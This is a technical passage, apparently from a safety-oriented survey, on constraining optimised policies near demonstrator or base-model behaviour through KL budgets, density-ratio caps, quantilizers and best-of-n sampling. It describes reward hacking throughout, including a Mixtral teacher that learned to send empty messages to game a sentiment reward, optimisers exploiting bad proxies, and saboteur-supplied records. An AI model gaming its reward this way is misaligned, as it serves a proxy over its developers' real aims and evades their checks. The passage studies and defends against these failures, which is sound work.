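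The error can be much larger when the network can't represent π*. Many robot policies use a Gaussian, a single bell curve over each action. Suppose drivers approaching an obstacle steer to −1 (left) half the time and to +1 (right) the other half, and any setting between −0.5 and 0.5 causes a crash. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it crashes 38 per cent of the time, although no demonstrator did. Reward weighting helps little unless it strongly favours one side. With 90 per cent of the weight on the right, the fitted policy still crashes 29 per cent of the time, and with 99 per cent, it crashes 0.8 per cent of the time.

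*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) describes the same failure and traces it to the direction of the KL divergence. Cloning minimises an average over the demonstrators' actions, which pushes the learner to cover all of them. The reverse divergence averages over the learner's actions, so it heavily penalises steering where the demonstrators almost never did. In the paper's experiments, learners trained with it settled on one of the demonstrators' options. For the drivers, that would double the probability of one safe action. But the reverse divergence requires an estimate of μ for actions that may not be in the data.

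A more flexible network can represent both options. Diffusion models, for example, generate an action by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. But flexibility doesn't guarantee that the probability of a crash is exactly zero. Suppose a simpler generator turns one normally distributed random number z into a steering setting through a continuous function. If some values of z give −1 and others give +1, the values between them must produce every setting in between. If the function crosses the crash range, from −0.5 to 0.5, while z moves by 0.01 near zero, the car crashes 0.4 per cent of the time. For a crash rate of one in a million, the function would have to cross that range while z moves by only 0.0000025.

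### How far fitted policies stray

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared ways of turning the same value estimates into a policy, including advantage-weighted regression and DDPG+BC. DDPG+BC moves the policy's actions toward higher estimated value, with a cloning term to keep the policy near the data. Across eight simulated environments, it did as well as or better than advantage-weighted regression in 15 of 16 comparisons. On a walking task with exploratory data, DDPG+BC scored 191 and advantage-weighted regression scored 99.

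Park and colleagues attribute this partly to where the actions can lie. Advantage-weighted regression produces actions inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region that contains every demonstrated action and all the points between them. DDPG+BC can follow the value estimate somewhat outside the hull. They consider staying inside the hull a limitation, though a safety designer might welcome it. But the hull can include actions outside the support. For example, a steering setting of 0 is inside the hull of −1 and +1, but it hits the obstacle.

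Their second explanation is that a few examples with large weights can dominate training. The usual formula for the effective number of examples is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Since each weight is proportional to a density ratio, for n records this is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{n\,(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]} \;=\; \frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\mu)}.$$

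In the courier example, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 735 at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it falls to about 12, because almost all the weight is on the ten or so records of C, the dash through the construction site. A policy that departs further from the demonstrators is therefore harder to fit accurately. Park and colleagues found that advantage-weighted regression overfitted severely when the dataset was small and β was one third.

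To examine how well policies handle unfamiliar states, they also let trained policies continue learning from their own experience on six tasks and compared the policies' actions with an expert's. In many cases, accuracy improved on the states the policies visited but didn't change on the dataset's states. Accuracy on the visited states was also the better predictor of performance.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) identifies the same limitation in every variant of behavioural cloning it covers. The policy's own errors lead to states that the training data don't include, and these errors can compound. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites an earlier result that an imitator's error over T steps can reach T²ε if it errs with probability ε per action in the demonstrators' states. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the limit is 1, compared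 with 0.01 if errors did not compound.

In a state the demonstrators never reached, the data do not determine μ(a|s), so neither a support constraint nor a density constraint is well defined there. Park and colleagues recommend collecting data from as many states as possible, even if the demonstrators' actions are noisier. This defines the constraints in more states, but the noise adds more bad actions to the support.

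### Choosing an action at deployment

The guarantees assume that the policy samples its actions. Developers often have it take the most likely action instead, which can greatly change the density ratios. In the courier example at β = 0.75, C has a probability of 0.38, but A, the usual route, is slightly more likely, so a policy that always takes the most likely action never takes C. At β = 0.7, C has a probability of 0.49 and is the most likely action, so such a policy takes it every time.

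A quantilizer also loses its cap under this rule. Suppose the top tenth of the demonstrator policy consists of 100 actions, each with a probability of 0.001. The 0.1-quantilizer raises each probability tenfold, to 0.01. But if the system always picks the same one of these actions, that action becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was among the demonstrators. Taking the average action is no safer, because averaging can produce an action the demonstrators never took, such as going straight ahead when they all went left or right.

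Language models have similar settings. In some tests in *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled each token from the smallest set that held at least 95 per cent of the probability. This removes the least likely tokens and makes each of the others up to 1.05 times as likely. A 200-token text made entirely of permitted tokens can therefore become up to 28,500 times as likely.

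Park and colleagues tested a more direct change, which shifts each sampled action in the direction that increases its estimated value. This often improved returns, but the formula does not limit how far the shifted action can be from the demonstrators' behaviour.

### When the demonstrator policy is an estimate

To enforce a constraint, a designer has to know μ, which is hardest to estimate for rare actions. If the designer estimates an action's probability μ by counting it in n records, the typical relative error is about 1/√(nμ). With 10,000 records of the couriers' state, the error is about 3 per cent for B, the harmless quicker route, and 32 per cent for C. An action that the demonstrators take once in 100,000 times is missing from 90 per cent of datasets this size. In the rest, its estimated probability is at least ten times too high, so a density-ratio cap of ten would let the policy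 take it at least 100 times as often as the demonstrators do.

Sampling error can also let a harmful action pass a support threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and the action's true probability is 0.0008. The action should fail, but it passes in about 28 per cent of datasets with 10,000 records. A policy that maximises the proxy reward may then take that action every time.

The effect on the quantilizer's bound is easy to calculate. Let μ̂ be the estimate, and suppose the policy obeys the cap relative to it. If no cost exceeds c_max, then

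$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;\le\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\mu}[c] \;\le\; \rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[c] + c_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\mu,\mu)\big),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that the estimate puts in the wrong place. The cap multiplies the estimation error along with the demonstrators' cost. If the estimate misplaces 1 per cent of its probability, a cap of ten adds up to 0.1 to the couriers' expected cost, which began at 0.001.

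With continuous actions, designers need a model of the density of the demonstrators' actions. Gao and colleagues explain that their support method needs a more accurate model than SPOT does because its penalty switches on abruptly at the threshold. A small error there can apply the full penalty to a permitted action or remove it from a forbidden one. They found the usual density model, a conditional variational autoencoder, too inaccurate and replaced it with a diffusion model. They also made the penalty switch on gradually so that the policy could learn from it. As a result, actions near the threshold receive only part of the penalty.

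Density models can be especially misleading far from the data. Rudner and colleagues studied Gaussian networks trained on expert demonstrations. A good model's uncertainty should grow in unfamiliar states, but the spread of these networks' predictions shrank almost to zero there. The KL divergence from such a model can then become enormous. Suppose the learned policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean differs from the model's by 0.5. The divergence is 1.6 nats if the model's standard deviation is 0.5, but about 1,300 nats if it is 0.01.

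In states where the model has no evidence, the penalty then pulls the learned policy towards whatever action the model predicts. Rudner and colleagues showed that this makes training slow and unstable. Setting a minimum spread stops the divergence from growing without limit, but they argue that it still gives the learner poor guidance. They instead used a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. This produced much better policies, but a wider distribution permits more actions, so the constraint is looser in unfamiliar states.

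### Why a careful imitator leaves room for harm

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, showed how an optimiser can exploit that freedom. They start from the fact that KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action, and an imitator takes it once in a thousand times. The divergence from the demonstrators to the imitator, which training minimises, is only 0.001. If a learned policy is identical to the imitator, the divergence from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the demonstrators is infinite.

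The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, ξ. ξ considers every computable policy the demonstrators might be following, initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights as it observes the demonstrators. A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise a score U while staying close to ξ in KL divergence.

Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let v be any value below the best achievable expected score. Once E happens, some policy has an expected score above v and satisfies

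$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\xi) \;<\; \frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)}{\log 2}.$$

Here K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The divergence covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, not a single action.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the demonstrators with a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then switches to pursuing U. If the switch takes Δ extra bits of program, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Observing the demonstrators before E happens can't separate the two, so the imitator must keep at least 2^−Δ of its belief on such variants. An agent that behaves as these variants predict has a divergence of at most Δ·log 2 nats, which is about half the limit in the theorem.

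If Δ is 100 bits, the total is 69 nats, however long the agent pursues U. More demonstrations do not reduce the total unless they include E. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. More data therefore hardly increases the KL divergence that a designer can safely allow.

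A density-ratio cap relative to the same imitator is much stricter than a KL budget. If the imitator assigns the harmful plan a probability of 2^−100, a cap of ten limits the agent to ten times that probability, while a KL budget of 69.4 nats lets it follow the plan every time. The cap still lets the agent multiply any probability the imitator wrongly assigns to harm by up to ten, and that probability can be substantial when the plan is simple.

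Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the score become more probable, even if the imitator is perfect. They do not recommend replacing KL with total variation distance.

### The teacher who said nothing

The theorem applies to an imitator that no computer could run exactly, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The original model played a student, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning played a teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

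They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty but couldn't find a suitable strength, because a weak penalty became negligible once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy and a strong one stopped the teacher from learning. They therefore built a network that kept the divergence from the original model within a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, then discarded one of the four because it scored much lower than the others.

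The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies that the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Starting this pattern used up much of the budget, but once both sides were silent, the original model also assigned high probability to silence, so continuing used very little more of it. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, so that more rewards fitted into the conversation.

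In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's transcripts better than the 20-nat teacher's 89 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as in shorter conversations, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence, since behaviour can change completely even when the average divergence per token is small.

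They also argue that the original model made silence too likely. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers go silent that often with such students, though they did not measure this in the training data. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's assumption that high-scoring strategies are generally simple, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

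### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a different imitator, designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It ranks its models of the demonstrators by their probability given the data. It keeps each model whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability a demonstrator is asked to choose the action.

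Suppose three models of the couriers remain:

| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.002 | n/a |
| Second model | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | n/a |
| Third model | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0 | n/a |
| Cautious imitator | 0.850 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.052 |

One plausible model says that the demonstrators never take C, so the imitator never takes it on its own.

If the true demonstrator policy is among the remaining models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the real demonstrators. The same reasoning applies to a density-ratio cap. If π gives every action at most ρ times the imitator's probability, it also gives every action at most ρ times the real demonstrators' probability. The quantilizer's bound then holds relative to the real demonstrators,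 with no term for estimation error.

The designer has to choose α low enough to keep the true policy in the set. If α is less than δ times the initial weight on the true policy, that policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. A lower α keeps more models in the set, so they disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often. If the models agree on only 5 per cent of the probability in some state, even a policy with a cap of ten has to ask for help there at least half the time.

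Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the imitator's probability of asking for help at each step, the expected sum of those cubes is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. The bound still allows more than 10,000 requests in a million steps if the probability falls slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of steps. In their toy example, an imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing among about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left.

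Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models. But they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the trained models cover all the important possibilities.

### Do language models stay within their practical support?

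A language model samples each token from a softmax, which exponentiates the network's scores and rescales them to add up to one. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every finite text. The strict support constraint therefore excludes nothing when μ is the original model, and the model already violates it when μ is the people who wrote its training text.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models could find a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts, often thousands. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks such as whether a final answer is correct. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained model still solved 93 to 99 per cent of the questions that the original had solved. At most 2 per cent of the questions it solved were ones the original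 had not. One model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 new questions but no longer solved 175 that the original had.

Most of the improvement came from making existing successes more common. On a set of graph-colouring problems, the trained model solved 96 per cent on the first attempt and the original solved 12 per cent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. The original model may even have been able to solve the questions that only the trained model solved. If it fails a question 8,192 times, its true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95 per cent confidence. Likewise, if a developer samples a model 8,192 times and finds no harmful behaviour, the true rate of such behaviour could still be that high.

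Supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to reward-weighted imitation, changes models more broadly than reinforcement learning does. When Wu and colleagues applied both methods to the same model and dataset, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found a similar contrast in token probabilities. Reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged at more than 83 per cent of positions with one method and more than 98 per cent with another, while supervised fine-tuning changed them at many more positions.

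The Qwen team generated answers with the original model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models differed substantially. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens this way raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 8 per cent to more than 25 per cent, the trained model's level. A harmful change in behaviour could also come from a similarly small share of tokens.

Where the two models differed, the trained model's most likely token was usually one of the original's top three. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found the same in 89 to 99 per cent of cases at the positions that changed most. The start of answers to mathematics problems was an exception. After training on following instructions, the models' most likely first token had an average probability under the original models of 1.9 per cent in one case and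 0.4 per cent in the other. If the trained models always chose these tokens, they would be about 53 and 250 times as likely as before. A support threshold of 1 per cent would on average exclude the second token but let the first rise to any probability.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests why the probability of such tokens can rise. Its gradient analysis finds that training updates are concentrated on low-probability tokens. A KL penalty slows these changes but also limits learning. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on following instructions, weak penalties only delayed the loss of its mathematical ability. The strongest penalty largely prevented the loss but gave the smallest improvement in following instructions. They trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

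## How can a density-ratio cap be enforced, and what does it cost?

A designer can enforce a density-ratio cap without knowing how likely the demonstrators were to take each action, for example by limiting the share of training weight that any single demonstration receives or the number of candidate actions the policy chooses among. The weight clipping that developers already use looks similar but doesn't guarantee a cap. Every cap also limits how often the policy can take good actions that the demonstrators rarely took, and choosing its level requires estimating harms that may never have appeared in the data.

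### What weight clipping limits

Exponential weights are occasionally so large that a few examples produce enormous updates to the network, a problem called exploding gradients. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues capped the weights at 20. At their temperature of 0.05, all actions with an advantage above 0.15 therefore get the same weight.

In the courier example at β = 0.5, C (the undesirable dash through the construction site) has an advantage of 4.9 and a weight of about 17,900. Clipping that weight to 20 cuts the learned probability of C from 0.93 to 0.015 and the average proxy reward from 4.69 to 0.52.

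At β = 0.05, the policy would take C every time without the clip. The clip gives B, the harmless quicker route, the same weight as C. The policy then takes B 94 per cent of the time and C 0.9 per cent, for an average reward of 0.99. With clipped weights, a lower temperature can raise the average reward and make the policy slightly safer.

But the clip limits the weight, and the density ratio is the weight divided by its average under the demonstrators:

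$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} = \frac{\min(w(a),\,20)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\min(w,\,20)\big].$$

Advantage weights always average at least 1 without clipping, but clipping can push the average far below 1. Suppose the demonstrators take one action 1 per cent of the time for a reward of 100, and every other action earns 0. The average reward is 1, so the other actions have an advantage of −1 and, at β = 0.1, a weight of 0.000045. The rare action's weight is clipped to 20, which makes the average weight Z about 0.2. The rare action's density ratio is then about 100, and the policy takes it 99.98 per cent of the time. An action that the demonstrators take once in a million times can dominate in the same way if its reward is a few million.

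Clipping also makes the result change when a constant is added to every reward, which would have no effect without the clip. If the weights in this example use raw rewards of 0 and 100, the common actions have a weight of 1, and the rare action ends up with a probability of 17 per cent. Subtracting 1 from every reward raises that probability to 99.98 per cent.

### Capping each demonstration's share

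A designer can fix this by limiting each demonstration's share of the total weight. Suppose there are N demonstrations of a one-step task in a single state, with actions a₁ to a_N drawn from the demonstrator policy μ. The designer gives them weights w₁ to w_N that add up to one, with none above κ/N, where κ is at least 1. The learned policy picks a demonstration at random according to these weights and repeats its action. For any non-negative cost,

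$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,c(a_i) \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N c(a_i).$$

Each demonstration has the demonstrators' expected cost, E_μ[c], so the sum on the right averages N·E_μ[c] over the datasets the designer might have collected. The learned policy's expected cost, averaged over the same datasets, is therefore at most κ·E_μ[c].

The proof holds however the designer chooses the weights, even if they depend on every reward in the dataset, including wrong ones. The demonstrations don't have to be independent, as long as each one on its own follows μ.

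With no cap, a single demonstration can receive all the weight, which corresponds to κ = N. The factor in the guarantee is then N, so the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows. A policy can come close to this factor. If the couriers' dataset has 100 records and the policy takes C whenever C appears in them, its expected cost averages 0.095 over datasets, 95 times the demonstrators' own. With 1,000 records, it averages 0.63.

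The rule also avoids having to estimate how often a rare action occurs. In the earlier example of an action that 90 per cent of datasets miss, a cap of κ = 10 lets the policy take the action at least 100 times too often in the datasets that contain it. The policy never takes the action in the datasets that miss it, so on average across all datasets it takes the action at most ten times too often.

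An unlucky dataset can produce a worse policy than the average suggests, but by Markov's inequality, at most one dataset in five can produce a policy whose expected cost is more than five times the guaranteed level. A separate bound on sabotage holds for every dataset. If a saboteur supplies m of the N records, those records together control at most κm/N of the policy's behaviour. With κ = 10, someone who contributes one record in a thousand controls at most 1 per cent.

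If the designer clips the weights at κ/N and then rescales them all to sum to one, the clipped weights rise above the limit again. The designer must instead hold the clipped weights at κ/N and scale up only the others, repeating this if another weight crosses the limit.

The other mistake is to apply one limit to a whole dataset that covers many states. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records come from one state. With κ = 10, a single record can have a weight of up to 0.0001. If one of the 1,000 has that weight and the other 999 have almost none, the policy copies that one record nearly every time it reaches the state. The designer should normalise the weights within each state and limit each weight to κ/n, where n is the state's number of records. A state with only one record doesn't raise the average cost, because copying one randomly drawn demonstration has the same expected cost as letting a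 demonstrator act.

The proof applies to the weighted records that the network is trained to reproduce, but not necessarily to the trained network, which may not reproduce them.

### Limiting the number of candidates

Proxy reward under the κ/N rule is highest when the best-scoring N/κ demonstrations each get the maximum weight of κ/N and the others get zero. This is top-q filtering with q = 1/κ, the finite-dataset version of the quantilizer.

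A language-model developer can apply the same idea when the model runs. The demonstrator policy μ is then the original model, and the developer can draw as many new responses from it as the budget allows. Best-of-n sampling can return a particular response y only if y is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n·μ(y). So the density ratio never exceeds n, whatever the scores are. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two responses have the same score:

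$$\pi(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The two differ by μ(y), and raising them to the power n multiplies that difference by at most n.

This cap is easier to trust than one that depends on estimated probabilities. It applies to complete responses, so it doesn't multiply over tokens. It also works for continuous actions and holds whatever the range of the scores.

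Papers usually describe best-of-n by its KL divergence instead. Beirami and colleagues prove that the standard formula, log n − (n−1)/n, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 for any n.

Even a correct KL figure understates the safety of best-of-n. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats. A KL budget of that size would allow a one-in-a-million event to happen 48 per cent of the time, but best-of-1,000 can raise its probability to at most one in a thousand. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions, best-of-n approaches the best policy for a given KL limit when log n equals that limit. A KL limit of 10 nats then corresponds to choosing among about 22,000 responses.

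Best-of-n achieves less expected reward than a quantilizer with the same density-ratio cap. With ten candidates, the couriers' policy still takes A, the usual route, 34 per cent of the time, because the ten often include no better action. A better procedure is to draw 100 candidates and pick one at random from the best ten. No candidate has more than a one-in-ten chance of selection, so by the κ/N argument the density ratio is at most 100/10 = 10. Drawing more candidates, while still picking from the best tenth, brings the policy closer to an exact quantilizer and keeps the cap at 10.

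Rejection sampling can produce other reweighted policies. If the desired density ratio never exceeds M, we draw a response from the original model and accept it with probability equal to its desired ratio divided by M. If we reject it, we draw another. This takes M draws on average, so a looser cap needs more computation. Huang and colleagues use this method to sample from the best policy under a χ² penalty. They first draw a batch of responses to estimate the threshold below which a response gets no weight, then run rejection sampling with that threshold for up to N draws. If they reject all N, they return one more draw without testing it.

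With R = 1 and β = 0.05, as in the earlier comparison of the two penalties, this takes about 20 draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, while sampling from the exponential policy takes about 485 million. A developer who tries to sample from the exponential policy with a realistic number of draws will therefore get a different policy. The number of draws caps the density ratio more tightly than the exponential formula does, because a sampler that returns one of N draws can't exceed a ratio of N.

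In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) suggest best-of-Poisson, a method that approximates exponential weighting while limiting the density ratio. It draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, then returns the one with the highest score. Its density ratio is at most the average number of draws. When scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its KL divergence exceeds that of exponential weighting with the same average score by less than 0.01 nats.

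Designers can spread any scores evenly between 0 and 1 by replacing each with its percentile rank u. If the weight is exp(λu), the largest density ratio is λ/(1 − exp(−λ)), which is barely above λ once λ reaches 5. Rewards of 5 and 5 million then get the same weight if they have the same rank.

The next table applies these methods to the couriers, with a cap of about ten for every method except clipping.

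| Method | Limit on the density ratio | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C (= expected cost) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights clipped at 20, β = 0.5 | none fixed in advance | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.015 | 0.52 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.5, each share at most 10/N | 10 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.54 | 10.2 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
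| Exponential weights on percentile ranks, λ = 10 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Random choice from the best 10 of 100 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Best tenth of the demonstrations | 10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.04 |

Developers also train models to imitate best-of-n samples, which avoids drawing n responses for every user. Beirami and colleagues cite Llama 2, whose developers fine-tuned it on such samples. The ideal imitator keeps the cap of n for a single response, but the caps multiply over repeated rounds, as they do for quantilizers. A total cap of ten over five rounds allows a cap of only about 1.6 per round.

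### Carey's three tasks

Carey tested quantilizers against plain imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimiser could exploit. In Mountain Car, the aim is to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right, so the optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned forward and fell over. The third task was the Video Pinball game described earlier. The datasets held 901, 3,835 and 380 human demonstrations, and the results cover values of q from 0.5 to 0.01, with five training runs each.

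Quantilizers had a higher true reward than the optimisers on all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than imitation, but quantilizers with larger values of q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, the one task where the hidden reward is never positive. That guarantee limits hidden harm but doesn't ensure better performance than imitation. But lowering q didn't clearly raise the game score either, which suggests that the networks were failing to reproduce the demonstrations. The 0.1-quantilizer had only 38 games to learn from and the 0.01-quantilizer about four, too few to teach a network to play from images. Carey also warns that a quantilizer trained on a sample only approximates the ideal one.

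In Hopper, the experiment that most favours quantilizers, the policies used the average predicted movement of each joint instead of sampling a movement. An average can be an action that no demonstrator took, as in the example of steering around an obstacle, so the experiment didn't enforce a cap on individual actions. In all three tasks, the quantilizers cloned filtered trajectories, which preserves the cap only under the conditions described earlier. The results are evidence that learning from better demonstrations can be robust to a bad proxy, but they don't test the bound on harm.

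### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

More recent experiments use language models and much larger caps. Huang and colleagues derive a limit on how much best-of-n can lose because of errors in the reward model. If the root-mean-square error on the original model's responses is e, then a density ratio of at most n limits the average error on the chosen responses to e√n, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With e = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1, the whole scale, for n = 10,000. They prove that on some problems the loss grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

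They then compared best-of-n with their χ² method using 8,192 candidates per question. The main results use Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) repeated the comparison with 4,096 candidates and tested two more methods that add random noise to the scores. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the original model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

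| Reward model | Best of 8,192 (Huang) | χ² method (Huang) | Best of 4,096 (Jain) | Noisy best of 4,096 (Jain) | Noisy χ² method (Jain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | −1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Armo, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the top-scoring response from thousands was worse than not choosing at all. The χ² method did not significantly outperform best-of-n with the two strongest reward models. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because each answer is either right or wrong, so the best policy treats all correct answers alike. Their theory predicts that best-of-n works well in that case if n is well chosen. They picked the best penalty strength for each comparison, so a developer without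 the correct answers might get worse results.

The noisy version of best-of-n adds a random amount to each score before choosing the highest. With Gumbel noise of scale σ, this is the same as choosing among the n responses with probability proportional to exp(score/σ). Its density ratio is at most the smaller of n and exp(R/σ). Jain and colleagues chose the noise to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. If one person's data can move any score by at most 0.1, noise of scale 0.25 ensures that adding or removing that data multiplies a response's probability by at most 2.2. This also limits a saboteur's influence, although the factor compounds when many records are false.

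Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It can rise and then fall, the usual pattern of reward hacking, but it can also fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point.

To test it, they used 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only among the highest-scoring ones. Even with just the top 5 per cent affected, a tuned soft version of best-of-n achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than the ordinary version once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Several of these showed the same rise and fall. In some runs the proxy was so poor that the original model was best.

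HedgeTune needs a calibration sample with true rewards, perhaps from a more expensive judge, so it protects poorly against rare harm. If each C does harm worth 10 units of reward, the best n for the couriers is 27. But 37 per cent of 1,000-record calibration samples contain no C. In those samples, the estimated true reward keeps rising with n, so the algorithm finds no point at which to stop.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses instead

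In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they restrict every unusual response, including the good ones. They keep best-of-n but subtract a penalty from the score of any response that looks unfamiliar. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. If the network predicts a response's features poorly, that response is probably unlike those the reward model can judge.

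On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n with the OASST reward model reached 79.3 per cent accuracy but fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at 512. The penalty also helped on two other benchmarks, although the second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates from 1.7 to 11.0 per cent. Using the penalty without the reward model gave 22.1 per cent, so the reward model was lowering accuracy on those tasks.

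The penalty doesn't change the cap, because the policy still chooses one of 512 responses and can make any of them up to 512 times as likely. The penalty helps if the harmful responses look unfamiliar, but a careful saboteur would try to make them look ordinary. The two protections are easy to combine because the cap holds for any scoring rule. For example, a developer can rank 100 responses by penalised score and choose at random from the best ten.

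All these experiments measure accuracy, which can show that a reward model is often wrong but can't reveal a harm that occurs once in a million responses. They also used far looser caps than a safety designer would choose. Jain and colleagues report that, with the OASST reward model on GSM8K, noisy best-of-n overtakes ordinary best-of-n at well below 100 candidates. A developer with a weak reward model therefore has little reason to want a cap in the thousands.

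### Good rare actions stay rare

The density-ratio cap would limit C just as much if C were a new, perfectly safe road instead of a dash through a construction site. With ρ = 10, the couriers could use the road at most 1 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 1.04 instead of the 5 they would earn by always using it. Making an action with a probability of 0.001 standard practice requires ρ = 1,000, which would also allow harmful actions to become up to 1,000 times as likely.

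The same limit applies to problem-solving. If the original model solves a problem in a fraction p of attempts, a policy with a cap of ρ solves it in at most a fraction ρp. A cap of ten allows near-certain success on problems the model already solves a tenth of the time, but at most 1 per cent success on those it solves once in a thousand attempts. The cap therefore most restricts rare discoveries, such as an unusual proof that the model finds once in thousands of attempts. An automatic proof checker removes much of the danger for proofs, and a developer who trusts the checker completely may not need a tight cap.

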